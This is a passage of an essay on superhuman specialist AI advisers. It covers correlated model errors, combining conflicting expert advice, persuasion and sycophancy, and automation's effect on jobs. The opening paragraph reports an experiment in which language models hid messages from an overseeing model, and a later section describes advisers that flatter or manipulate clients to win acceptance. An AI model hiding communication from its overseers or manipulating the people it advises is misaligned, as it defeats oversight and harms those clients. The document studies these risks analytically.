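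Today's language models are a harder test for it, because models from rival companies have learned from much of the same public text. Hammond and colleagues report an experiment in which one model tried to hide a message in ordinary writing for another model to read, while an equally capable model looked for anything suspicious. GPT-4 succeeded 26 percent of the time and GPT-3.5 18 percent. The models succeeded more often when sender and receiver shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked. Two advisers trained on the same data could share such knowledge, especially if a specialist from another field was checking them.

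Critics can also fail together without colluding. Drexler's design relies on at least one critic noticing a bad answer. If they all have the same blind spot, none of them will object, and the client is no better off than if they had colluded.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models make the same mistakes in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In one of their data sets, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

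They also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms judged independently, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm picked a language model at random to rank the applicants, about 20 percent got none. If one model underrates an applicant, the next firm's model may well do the same.

Research from 2026 mostly confirms that different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent.

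It is still unclear whether better models are becoming more alike. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that stronger models wrote programs that failed in ways less similar to those of other models, the reverse of what Kim and colleagues found. The tasks may explain the difference. Models can all choose the same plausible wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, but a program can be faulty in many more ways.

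A standard formula converts correlation into a more intuitive number. If *N* systems answer the same question and their errors have an average correlation of *r*, then averaging their answers is worth about as much as averaging

*N* / (1 + (*N* – 1)*r*)

independent ones. The correlations below come from three 2026 studies. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers rough numerical estimates. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared three older models' forecasts on 568 questions about world events. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) covers groups of forecasting agents that run on one model.

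| Who answers | Error correlation | Number of answers | Worth this many independent ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small model, asked repeatedly | 0.91 | 30 | 1.1 |
| Different small models | 0.59 | 30 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | 0.77 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Forecasting agents on one model | 0.68 | 10 | 1.4 |
| Human forecasters | about 0.2 | 3 | 2.1 |

The human figure is the midpoint of Spiro's range of 0.1 to 0.3. Three people are therefore worth more than 30 of the small models in this respect, although a single excellent model can still be more accurate than all three people. Agreement among advisers is clearly weaker evidence than it looks.

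### Many brands on one model

The table also shows why a market with many AI brands may contain very few independent systems. Companies that adapt the same general-purpose model change its subject matter and style, but it keeps most of what it learned in its original training. If the underlying model misreads figures laid out in a certain way, the health adviser will misread laboratory results in that layout and the money adviser will misread accounts. A faulty update to the model can make every product that uses it worse on the same day.

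*The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes this danger in an investment system with 21 agents, each of which builds a portfolio by a different method. If all the agents run on one language model, the apparent diversification can turn into "a single hidden bet". The paper suggests using models from several developers and adding conventional software that doesn't depend on a language model.

Buying systems from different developers does not by itself ensure that they make different mistakes. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) used a model from Google's Gemma family to check two of Alibaba's Qwen models. Gemma's errors resembled those of the larger Qwen model more closely than the two Qwen models' errors resembled each other, although the researchers had expected Gemma to make different mistakes from the Qwen models.

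A buyer could directly measure how much two models differ. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected ordinary written answers from 38 models and compressed them in pairs. Two texts that share many patterns take up less space when compressed together than two that don't. On different tests, the least similar pairs of models, after a correction for how often each character appeared, shared about half as many errors beyond chance as the most similar pairs. That is a useful reduction, but Tieman and Markou did not test whether a team of models chosen this way gives better answers.

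These results all concern present-day language models. Stockfish and AlphaFold share neither training data nor tasks, so there is no reason to expect them to fail together. A market of specialists built separately from scratch could be much more robust than today's. But building each one separately would cost more, and two medical systems trained on the same journals would still repeat those journals' errors.

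### Crashes that are too fast for people to stop

Automated trading shows what can happen when narrow systems react to one another faster than people can follow. One example, cited by Hammond and colleagues, is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. The two US regulators that investigated it traced the trigger to an investment company selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in share prices. Its program sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

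High-frequency trading programs bought many of these contracts and then began selling them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, so the first program sold faster, even though there were few real buyers. Share prices, which were already down that day, fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes. Some shares briefly traded for a penny.

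This could have happened without any of the programs malfunctioning. The selling program used trading volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales, which is normally reasonable, but the other programs' trades made that sign misleading. Testing the selling program alone would not have revealed the problem. The regulators' account is not the only one. A British trader later pleaded guilty to placing deceptive orders that day, and prosecutors said those orders had contributed to the crash.

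An equally simple automatic rule ended the worst of it by stopping trading on the futures exchange for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices stabilised and then recovered. The pause was too short for a committee of experts to work out what was happening, but long enough to break the loop and let buyers return. US exchanges have since introduced automatic pauses for individual shares.

Superhuman money advisers could cause a similar crash in banking. Suppose millions of people let such advisers move their savings, and the advisers all notice the same small sign of trouble at a bank. Moving the money at once is good advice for each client, because those who wait may lose money. But if every adviser does this, a sound bank could run out of cash before its managers can react. Advisers built on the same model would be especially likely to act at the same moment. A compulsory delay on large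 transfers would give the bank and its regulator time to respond, but it would have to cover every adviser, because clients of an exempt adviser could withdraw their money first.

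## How to decide when expert systems disagree

Most clients will at some point get different recommendations from two expert systems and be unable to check the reasoning behind either. What they should do depends on the kind of disagreement.

### Sorting the disagreement

| Kind of conflict | Example from the shop owner's case | What she can do |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | One medical system expects her to need dialysis within a year, another within four | Compare the systems' records and combine their estimates |
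| Ends | The health adviser wants her to work less, the money adviser wants her to carry on | Decide how much health she would give up for money |
| Domain | The health and law advisers both answer the question of whether she is "unable to work" | Split the question |
| Combination | Two good recommendations do harm together | Show the whole plan to every adviser |

She can often tell which kind of disagreement it is by asking each adviser what would change its recommendation. If a new blood test would change the health adviser's recommendation, the dispute is about a fact. If the health adviser still recommends fewer hours when using all of the money adviser's figures, the two serve different goals.

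Disputes over which system's domain covers a question often disappear when someone splits the question. A health system might find that a patient can work twenty hours a week, while a legal system reads "unable to work" in her contract as unable to do the job full-time. Both can be right, because only the second answer depends on the contract's wording. If the systems still give different answers to the same part of the question, they disagree about a fact, and she should check how accurate each has been on that kind of question. A system's record in its own domain is no evidence about its answers elsewhere, so AlphaFold's accuracy on proteins would be no reason to trust it about drug doses.

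Harmful combinations of advice are the hardest to notice because the advisers don't appear to disagree. Suppose a woman's health adviser recommends three months of unpaid leave, and her money adviser recommends a savings account that pays more interest but allows no withdrawals for two years. Each recommendation is sensible alone, but together they leave her unable to pay her rent.

To catch this, she could send the complete plan to every adviser and ask whether anything in it changes that adviser's recommendation. This takes one check per adviser instead of one per pair, and it can also catch harm that arises only when three recommendations are combined. But every change to the plan requires another round, and advisers with conflicting goals might never stop revising. The method also fails if the advisers have too little information about one another's fields to detect the danger.

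### Five kinds of evidence about experts

Goldman (2001) asked in *Experts* how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. He defined an expert as someone with far more true beliefs about a domain than most people and the skill to answer new questions in it. He listed five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, the judgements of third parties (including formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. Some of these are much less useful when the experts are machines whose reasoning no human can check.

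Of the evidence a layperson can use to choose between experts, their arguments lose the most value when the experts are AI systems. A layperson usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true or whether they support the conclusion. Goldman thought laypeople could still learn something from watching a debate, because an expert who answers every objection probably knows more than one who never manages to. He warned that speed and polish are poor guides, since a well-coached witness has both. Two AI systems would both reply fluently within seconds, so a client would learn almost nothing from their manner about which one knows more. She can still check the few claims she knows about. If an adviser's argument assumes she fasted before a blood test, but she ate breakfast, she can spot the mistake without knowing any medicine.

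Agreement is worth something only if the experts are at least partly independent. Goldman showed this with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. Suppose that two experts, X and Y, both believe a claim. Then

new odds = old odds × P(X believes it | true) / P(X believes it | false) × P(Y agrees with X | true) / P(Y agrees with X | false).

The last fraction measures what Y's agreement adds. If Y is just as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, the fraction equals 1 and Y's agreement is no evidence that X is right, however reliable Y is.

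Suppose X accepts 80 percent of true claims and 20 percent of false ones. If X accepts a claim that started at even odds, the odds become 4 to 1, or 80 percent. Agreement from an equally good independent expert would raise them to 16 to 1, or 94 percent. Agreement from a disciple who repeats everything X says would leave them at 4 to 1. If Y agrees with X 90 percent of the time when the claim is true and 60 percent when it is false, Y's agreement raises the odds to 6 to 1, or 86 percent.

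Goldman's example was a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. An AI company could produce the same effect by running a thousand copies of one model, and even rival companies' models share many errors. A small group of independent experts can therefore outweigh a large group that copies its leaders. This is one of Goldman's reasons for thinking creationists would not gain credibility by outnumbering evolutionary biologists.

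Credentials have a similar weakness, because examiners usually certify people who share their methods and basic beliefs. An examiner who can't follow a system's reasoning can only test its results, so a credential for a superhuman adviser would only be a summary of its track record.

Evidence about advisers' interests is more useful, because a client can use it without understanding the domain. Goldman cites a study of published economic analyses of new cancer drugs. Of the analyses sponsored by non-profit organisations, 38 percent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. A client can ask who owns an adviser and whether the owner earns a commission on what the adviser recommends. The answers won't help her choose if both advisers have the same owner, or if a bias affects the whole field.

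Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence of all. His example was a prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130. Only an expert can judge the prediction today, but on that day anyone in Santa Fe can see whether it was right. Similarly, someone who knows nothing about engines can see that a mechanic's cars start again. Such successes are unlikely to be luck when there are thousands of possible answers, as when a doctor chooses a drug.

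Goldman admitted that laypeople seldom have experts' track records, and that a juror can't look for them. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a 2024 reply to Goldman, is more pessimistic. It accepts that laypeople have little hope of settling the issue for themselves, and also doubts that they can reliably reach a better-justified judgement when experts conflict.

This pessimism is more convincing for human experts than for machines. A developer can test a fixed version of an AI system on ten thousand old cases in an afternoon, more than a human expert could get through in a career. Comparing good systems takes many cases because they differ by so little. By the usual statistical standards, reliably distinguishing a system that is right 97 percent of the time from one that is right 94 percent of the time would take about 750 cases for each. A single client will never see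 that many, so somebody has to collect and publish the results.

Even a long record covers only the version of the system that produced it, and an update may behave differently. The record also provides little evidence about advice whose results nobody can observe. If the shop owner sells her half and regrets it, she will never find out how she would have felt if she had kept it.

### What people learn without feedback

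People are bad at judging an adviser when nobody tells them how its earlier advice turned out. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. The questions were hard enough that students in a trial run got only 47 percent right. Participants then discussed five of their answers with an AI model for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer always, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. The researchers used the fifth to measure how much participants still relied on the model.

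When the researchers revealed the right answer after each conversation, participants followed the helpful model 67 percent of the time and the unhelpful one 21 percent. Without this feedback, they did not learn which model to trust. The model that was always wrong persuaded them 48 percent of the time, and the model that was always right 38 percent. Participants tended to start with a lot of trust and lower it only when they saw mistakes.

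In another of the experiments, participants trusted AI advisers 83 percent of the time and human advisers 65 percent. A good record also helped the AI advisers more than the human ones. The puzzles had little at stake, and a patient might be more careful with advice about her own kidneys. But many of her questions will have no answer that she can check soon afterward.

### Combining two probabilities

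Suppose one medical system estimates a 90 percent chance that the shop owner will need dialysis within two years, and another estimates 60 percent. In odds, these are 9 to 1 and 1.5 to 1. There are at least three reasonable ways to combine them.

| Method | Calculation | Combined chance |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (90 + 60) / 2 | 75% |
| Average of the log-odds | √(9 × 1.5) = 3.7 to 1 | 79% |
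| Independent evidence, starting from even odds | 9 × 1.5 = 13.5 to 1 | 93% |

Log-odds are the logarithms of the odds. Averaging two of them is equivalent to multiplying the two odds and taking the square root.

The last result is higher than either estimate because it combines the evidence behind both. If the chance was 50 percent before anyone examined her, one system has found strong evidence that she will need dialysis and the other has found weak evidence. If one read her blood tests and the other read a scan, she has two separate reasons to expect dialysis, which together should make her more confident than either does alone.

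If both systems read the same blood tests, multiplying the odds would count those tests twice, so averaging the log-odds is safer. The plain average suits a case where she thinks one system has assessed her correctly and the other has made a mistake, but has no idea which. The figures of 90 percent and 60 percent then each have a half chance of being right, which gives 75 percent.

Most real cases fall between shared and separate evidence. If the systems' errors follow bell curves of the same size and have a correlation of *r*, then, starting from even odds,

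combined log-odds = (log-odds of the first + log-odds of the second) / (1 + *r*).

This gives 93 percent when *r* is 0 and falls to 79 percent as *r* approaches 1. It gives 81 percent at 0.77, the correlation Spiro found among three older language models, and 90 percent at 0.2, which is typical of human forecasters in the same comparison. Those correlations come from forecasts of world events, so they are only a rough guide to medicine.

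The starting point matters as much as the correlation. Suppose that 80 percent of patients like her need dialysis within two years, and both systems knew this. The system that says 60 percent has then found evidence against dialysis. The starting odds are 4 to 1, one system has multiplied them by 9/4 and the other by 1.5/4, so independent evidence gives

4 × 9/4 × 1.5/4 = 3.4 to 1,

or 77 percent. If only 10 percent of such patients need dialysis, the same two estimates combine to more than 99 percent. A client should therefore ask each adviser what it would have said before it saw her results.

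She may not need to settle any of this. If she would start looking for a buyer at any chance above 70 percent, all three methods give a high enough chance for her to start. If she would start only above 85 percent, it is worth finding out whether the systems used the same tests.

### Discounting advice and overvaluing it

Few people do this arithmetic. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) summarises earlier research showing that people give their own estimates too much weight and other people's too little. For instance, someone who starts at 50 percent, hears an adviser say 90 and settles on 60 has moved only a quarter of the way. People also like to pick the opinion that seems best, although this rarely beats a simple average.

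This habit would do more harm in a world of superhuman specialists. It makes some sense when an adviser knows only slightly more than the client, but if the adviser is far better, the client's own guess should count for almost nothing. Anything she knows that the adviser doesn't, such as how she has felt since changing her medicine, still matters a lot, but she should give the adviser that information instead of adjusting its answer herself.

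*What's the Difference?* (2026), a paper on self-diagnosis with AI, reports that people become more certain when advice agrees with their first judgement and may discount advice that contradicts it. A client who consults two systems and feels reassured by the one that agrees with her may end up more confident than if she had consulted neither.

Jones and colleagues describe some findings that people trust computers less than is rational, called algorithm aversion, and others that people trust them too much, called algorithm appreciation. How much people trust a machine seems to depend on the task. In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiments, people with a single AI adviser changed their answer to match it in 54 percent of disagreements about a stranger's income, but only 33 percent of disagreements about whether a defendant would reoffend, even though the advisers were equally accurate on both tasks.

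### When advisers serve different ends

Better facts can't settle every conflict. Suppose that someone receives a job offer that would bring in an extra $120,000 over several years, but the night shifts would cost 0.4 healthy years. A healthy year is a year in full health, so two years spent at 80 percent of full health would also lose 0.4. The money adviser recommends taking the job, the health adviser recommends refusing it, and neither disputes the other's figures. The job pays

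$120,000 / 0.4 = $300,000

for each healthy year it costs. If a healthy year is worth more than $300,000 to this person, they should refuse, and if it is worth less they should accept.

Neither adviser can say whether the money is worth the lost health. The money adviser can work out what $120,000 would buy, and the health adviser can describe what losing a healthy year would be like. Some health services put a price on a healthy year to decide which treatments to fund, but that price is meant for spending public money, not for deciding how much health a particular person with a mortgage and two small children should give up for money.

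The calculation also shows when a dispute about facts matters. If a second health adviser estimates the loss at 0.6 healthy years, the price falls to $200,000. Someone who values a healthy year at $100,000 should take the job on either estimate, and someone who values it at $500,000 should refuse it on either. Only someone whose figure is between $200,000 and $300,000 needs to find out which adviser is right.

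Many people have no such figure in mind and may answer inconsistently if asked for one. Drexler therefore recommends that advisory systems offer a set of options with different costs, benefits and risks for the client to compare directly. The systems can drop any option that is worse than another in some respect and better in none. In the job example, they might also find a new option.

| Option | Extra money | Healthy years lost | Best for someone who values a healthy year at |
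|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the job | $0 | 0 | More than $900,000 |
| Take it with fewer night shifts | $90,000 | 0.1 | $100,000 to $900,000 |
| Take it as offered | $120,000 | 0.4 | Less than $100,000 |

The reduced job pays $900,000 for each healthy year lost. Moving from the reduced job to the full one adds $30,000 but takes away another 0.3 healthy years, which is only $100,000 per healthy year lost. Almost anyone who was torn at $300,000 can now choose easily. Advisers can't tell people what to value, but they can often make the exact value matter less by finding better options.

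People may not simply choose whichever adviser recommends what they already want. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to leave a stable job for an art residency. Three AI advisers replied to each dilemma. One recommended the option that the person's values seemed to favour, for reasons based on those values. Another recommended the same option for reasons based on a competing value. The third appealed to the person's own values but recommended the opposite option.

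Participants chose the third adviser most often, in 40 percent of cases, perhaps because people want someone who shares their concerns but can tell them something new. However, the researchers inferred each person's favoured option from the questionnaire, so some participants may actually have preferred the opposite one.

The preference weakened when Park and colleagues asked participants which adviser they would use for new tasks, including some where it would draft messages or act for them. The share who wanted no adviser rose from 12 percent for a consultation to 38 percent when the adviser would act on its own. People seem more willing to hear an unwelcome recommendation than to let a system carry one out.

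### Voting among advisers

Taking a vote among several advisers can go wrong even if every adviser is consistent. Suppose the shop owner can claim on an insurance policy only if the policy was in force when she fell ill and it covers her illness. Three legal AI systems give these answers.

| | Policy in force? | Illness covered? | Can she claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System B | Yes | No | No |
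| System C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority thinks the policy was in force, and a majority thinks it covers her illness. Together these mean that she can claim, but a majority says she can't. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule can guarantee consistent results if it accepts any consistent set of opinions and treats all voters alike and all propositions alike.

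The usual solution is either to vote on the two premises and deduce the conclusion, or to vote on the conclusion alone. Suppose each system is right about each premise 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. If she can claim, voting on the premises gives the right answer 80 percent of the time, and voting on the conclusion only 70 percent. If she can't claim because one premise is false, voting on the premises gives the wrong answer 9 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for voting on the conclusion.

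So the choice depends on which mistake is worse. Filing a hopeless insurance claim means some unnecessary paperwork, while missing a valid one could lose her the full payment, so she should vote on the premises. The same problem might arise when a panel considering surgery must judge whether a tumour is dangerous and whether the patient would survive the operation. If an unnecessary operation were the greater danger, voting on the conclusion would be safer. In either case, an app that displays only the final votes would hide both the problem and the most useful next step, which is to take each disputed premise to the system with the best record on it.

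Majorities also put pressure on people. Tsuchiya and Baba had 260 people make 50 predictions each with help from one, three or five AI advisers. Participants predicted a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. The advisers were simple prediction programs, each right 70 percent of the time, and a language model put their reasons into ordinary words.

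On two of the tasks, participants were more accurate with advice from three programs than from one. On the income task, their accuracy rose from about 71 to 74 percent. With five programs, they were not significantly more accurate than with one on any task. If the programs' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right 78 percent of the time with three programs and 84 percent with five. But the programs had learned from the same data, so their errors probably overlapped, and participants did not always follow the majority.

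Participants usually followed a unanimous panel, whether it was right or wrong. On the income task, participants who started with the right answer kept it only 21 percent of the time when all three advisers were wrong, but 60 percent of the time when one adviser dissented from the wrong majority. Those who started with a wrong answer corrected it 90 percent of the time when all three advisers were right, but only 46 percent of the time when the panel was split. With five advisers, a three-to-two split lowered people's confidence without making them significantly more accurate.

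Tsuchiya and Baba recommend small panels that show the minority's view clearly. This is good advice as long as the dissent is real. A company could easily instruct one copy of a model to disagree, which might make clients more careful but would give them no new evidence.

### Handing the decision to an arbiter

Someone with five advisers would soon tire of keeping the records and combining the probabilities. An arbiter, a system that settles disagreements between other systems, could do this work and report a single recommendation. But an arbiter, like an orchestrator, needs some knowledge of every domain it connects, so the narrow systems would again depend on a general one.

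In their society of specialists, Belova and colleagues leave conflicts to the final checking stage, which can request more work from the specialists. They also suggest that specialists debate one another, each justifying its reasoning from its own knowledge graph or other formal model of its domain. They cite two existing debate systems that improved decisions.

A debate of this kind should work best when the specialists are answering the same question. If two medical systems predict different dates for dialysis, each can point to the links in its graph, and a checker can see whether either skipped a step. If a medical system and a legal system disagree about whether the shop owner should sell, both may be able to justify every step, because neither graph includes a way to weigh health against money. In their discussion of AI scientists, Belova and colleagues themselves describe reconciling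 conflicting information from several sources as an open problem.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more precise method in HetMedAgent, a system they built for heart patients and describe in *Why Specialist Models Still Matter*. One specialist model interprets reports of heart ultrasounds, another reads electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), and a general-purpose model, GPT-4o, turns their findings into a recommendation.

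Each specialist reports a finding in words along with a confidence between 0 and 1. Software then compares the meanings of the findings and gives each specialist a conflict score, which is higher the more its finding differs from the others'. A specialist's weight is proportional to

confidence × (1 – conflict).

GPT-4o receives these weights with the findings and takes them into account. Wang and colleagues chose not to multiply probabilities, the method used in the 93 percent calculation, because it requires each specialist to give well-calibrated probabilities for the same list of answers. Written descriptions of an ultrasound and an electrocardiogram don't share such a list.

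The system also calculates an overall uncertainty from the specialists' confidence, their average conflict and how well the steps of GPT-4o's reasoning fit together. If the uncertainty is above 0.5, a clinician reviews the case. This happened in 114 of 613 test cases, or 18.6 percent, and the system had done worse on those cases than on the rest. Adding the two specialists to GPT-4o raised its average score from 0.671 to 0.798, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Using the weights instead of treating the specialists equally accounted for about 0.02 of the increase.

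These results support combining specialist and general systems, but they show little about how to resolve conflict. With only two specialists, each differs from the other by the same amount, so their conflict scores are always equal and cancel out of the weights. If one has a confidence of 0.9 and the other 0.6, their weights are 0.6 and 0.4 whether they agree or contradict each other. Conflict could therefore affect only the decision to call a clinician in the main tests. Wang and colleagues list tests with more than two specialists as future work.

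With three specialists, the formula would give less weight to whichever one disagreed. Suppose all three have a confidence of 0.8, two give similar findings and have conflict scores of 0.3, and the third differs and has a score of 0.5. The third's weight falls from 33 to 26 percent. This is sensible if the three are independent, but if the two that agree share a blind spot, the formula gives more weight to their mistake.

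The confidence figures are also weak evidence, because they measure the probability a model assigned to its wording, which can differ from the probability that its answer is medically right. The uncertainty score doesn't measure how much harm a mistake would do, so a doubtful but trivial case goes to a clinician before a slightly less doubtful one in which a mistake could be fatal.

Both designs refer the hardest cases to a human expert. This is reasonable today, but it makes less sense if the specialist systems are superhuman. A doctor who is worse than either system at reading electrocardiograms can't settle a disagreement between them by rereading the same trace. The doctor could still help by examining the patient, ordering a test that neither system had considered, or asking what the patient wants.

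An arbiter with little knowledge of the domains could help settle some disagreements. It could store track records, notice when two advisers assume different dates, and ask the client how much money a healthy year is worth to her. It would still miss many of the links between fields, which the client would have to look out for herself. HetMedAgent avoids this difficulty by using a general-purpose model as its arbiter, as most developers probably would in December 2026.

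### Advice that is designed to persuade

All these methods assume that the advisers are trying to help the client choose well, but an adviser might be trying to get her to say yes. Drexler traces this danger to what developers reward. An adviser rewarded for the results that follow its advice gains by making clients more likely to accept that advice, so it may exaggerate the benefits or hide the risks. He suggests rewarding it for the results that would follow if the client accepted. Her likelihood of accepting then doesn't affect the adviser's score, so it gains nothing by manipulating her.

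Suppose plan A would improve a client's life by 10 points and half of clients would accept it, while plan B would improve it by 6 points and 95 percent would accept it. An adviser rewarded for actual results expects 5 points from A and 5.7 from B, so it recommends B. It could also recommend A and frighten more clients into accepting it. Under Drexler's rule, A scores 10 and B scores 6, so the adviser recommends A, and frightening clients would not raise its score.

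Developers should score a plan by what happens to clients after they agree to it, whether or not they follow it. A plan that requires two hours of exercise a day might work very well for anyone who followed it, but almost nobody would. Real results also come only from clients who accepted a plan, so if developers simply averaged those results, an adviser could raise its score by discouraging clients who were likely to do badly, much as a surgeon can improve a success rate by turning away the sickest patients.

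Drexler doesn't expect good design to be enough. If developers compete to have the most users, the most appealing advice will win, and he thinks such advice will often be harmful. He compares it to news, where the stories that attract the most attention are often false. With many specialist advisers, there would be a lot of this competition, since a client who disliked one health adviser could quickly switch to another.

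Research from 2026 suggests that the systems that win people over may be the ones that flatter them. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. In Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, people who discussed a donation with an AI adviser rated it more rational, trustworthy and convincing than people who talked to a human adviser rated theirs. They also rated it more sycophantic, so noticing the flattery did not stop them from trusting it.

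In that experiment, trusting an adviser did not appear to influence people's giving, as they made similar donations whether they had talked to an AI system, a human or nobody. This is mildly reassuring, but people may have firmer views about giving to charity than about the physics puzzles that Jones and colleagues used, or about which treatment to choose for a disease they have never heard of.

In the experiment by Park and colleagues, participants were most drawn to an adviser that appealed to their own values, even when it recommended the option those values seemed to oppose. A company that knew a client's values could use them to argue for whatever it wanted to sell. For example, it might tell a parent who cares most about family that a second mortgage would give the children a garden.

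A client can partly protect herself by asking for several options and their drawbacks before she reveals her preference, and by asking each adviser for the best case against its own recommendation. But she can't tell from a conversation whether the developer rewarded the adviser for good results or for repeat visits. Someone would have to inspect how the developer trained it, or follow many of its clients to see how they fared.

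## How to work out what happens to an occupation

The shop owner's five advisers give her advice that doctors, accountants, lawyers and counsellors now sell. Whether those people would keep their jobs depends on how good the AI systems are, what else the jobs involve, and how many more customers would come if the service were cheaper.

A forecast for any occupation takes four steps. The first is to list the tasks that fill the working week and the hours each one takes. The second is to mark those that a specialist system does better. The third is to find the remaining tasks that delay the rest, because every piece of work needs them and only a person can do them. The fourth is to estimate how much more of the service people would buy at a lower price.

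Suppose a lawyer spends ten hours on each partnership agreement: six on drafting, two on finding out what the partners want and two on settling their arguments. In a forty-hour week she can finish four agreements. If a specialist system takes over the drafting, she can finish ten. Even a drafting system ten times better would not raise that number, because each agreement still needs four hours of her time. If she also spends two hours checking each draft, she can finish fewer than seven.

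### Why automation raises pay in some jobs and lowers it in others

In economists' task-based account of automation, machines take over tasks, and what happens to workers depends on the tasks they have left. In its usual form, the account suggests that two jobs that lose similar tasks will fare similarly. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) gives a counterexample of two clerical jobs in the United States that fared differently, although computers took over many routine tasks in both.

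| | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | $13.07 | $18.17 | 1.62 million | 1.11 million |
| Inventory clerks | $14.30 | $12.43 | 0.54 million | 1.48 million |

Software took over accounting clerks' simpler tasks, such as basic bookkeeping, and left the problem-solving. Fewer people could do the remaining work, and pay rose. For inventory clerks, software and handheld scanners took over tracking and pricing, which had required training, and left counting and stocking. Almost anyone could now do the job, so more people entered it and pay fell.

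This explanation assumes that each worker has to do every task in the job that the machine does not. The hardest remaining task then determines who can be hired. Automating the expert tasks lowers the expertise a job requires, while automating the simpler ones raises it because workers then spend more of their time on the expert tasks. Routine tasks were among the simpler parts of an accounting clerk's job but among the more expert parts of an inventory clerk's, so automating them can have either effect.

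Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 occupations by comparing official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018. They measured expertise by vocabulary, treating rare, field-specific words as a sign of specialised knowledge. In a later essay, *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), they report that when an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18 percent. Employment tended to fall as required expertise rose. The measure is ingenious but crude, because it can miss difficult work that is described in common words, such as telling parents that their child has died, which is among the hardest things a doctor does.

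Autor and Thompson's evidence on pay is more convincing than their explanation for the changes in employment. The number of accounting clerks may have fallen because businesses needed only so much bookkeeping, however cheap it was. Autor and Thompson acknowledge this possibility, but their model rules it out by assuming that demand responds strongly to price. The growth of online shopping probably also created many of the new stockroom jobs.

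A narrow superintelligence would by definition outperform people at the hardest tasks in its domain. It would therefore tend to lower an occupation's pay and make it easier to enter, as happened to inventory clerks, unless the remaining tasks were also hard. The same system can affect two occupations differently. Proofreading is a chore for a professor but a skilled task for an editorial assistant, so a perfect proofreading system would save the professor time and make the assistant's training less valuable.

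### How demand affects the number of jobs

The lawyer's drafting takes 60 percent of her working time. If a system does it at negligible cost and prices also fall by 60 percent, an agreement that used to cost $1,000 now costs $400. The number of lawyers needed then depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 1 percent price cut raises sales by about 0.5 percent.

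Each agreement takes 0.4 times as much work as before. If the elasticity, *ε*, stays constant, sales are multiplied by 0.4^(–*ε*). Employment is therefore multiplied by

0.4 × 0.4^(–*ε*) = 0.4^(1 – *ε*).

If lawyers sold 100 agreements a month before, the results are as follows.

| Elasticity of demand | Agreements sold per month | Hours of lawyers' work | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|
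| 0.5 | 158 | 632 | –37% |
| 1 | 250 | 1,000 | None |
| 1.5 | 395 | 1,581 | +58% |

For other occupations, 0.4 can be replaced with the share of working time that people still have to supply. If machines took over 90 percent of the work, employment would fall by 68 percent at an elasticity of 0.5 and more than triple at 1.5. The elasticity determines whether employment rises or falls, and more automation makes the change larger. The formula gives absurd results near full automation, where an elasticity of 1.5 implies almost unlimited employment. In reality demand stops growing at some point, because few people want, for example, a second partnership agreement.

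Prices may also fall by less than costs. If law firms or the makers of the system keep half of the saving, the price falls only to $700. At an elasticity of 1.5, employment then drops by 32 percent instead of rising by 58 percent.

The formula also assumes that a lawyer works on every agreement. If the system is good enough, some clients will use it without a lawyer. If half of them do, the 58 percent gain becomes a 21 percent loss, even though people are buying far more agreements than before. This is probably the formula's most important omission for a world of superhuman advisers.

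Other omitted factors could help the profession. Demand can grow for reasons unrelated to price, such as an ageing population. New kinds of work also appear, and according to the MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, they pay a premium because few people yet have the expertise they require. US statistical agencies did not recognise web designers before 1990 or data scientists before 2018. But Autor and Thompson point out that the people who get the new jobs are usually not those whose skills have lost their value.

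### Chess players

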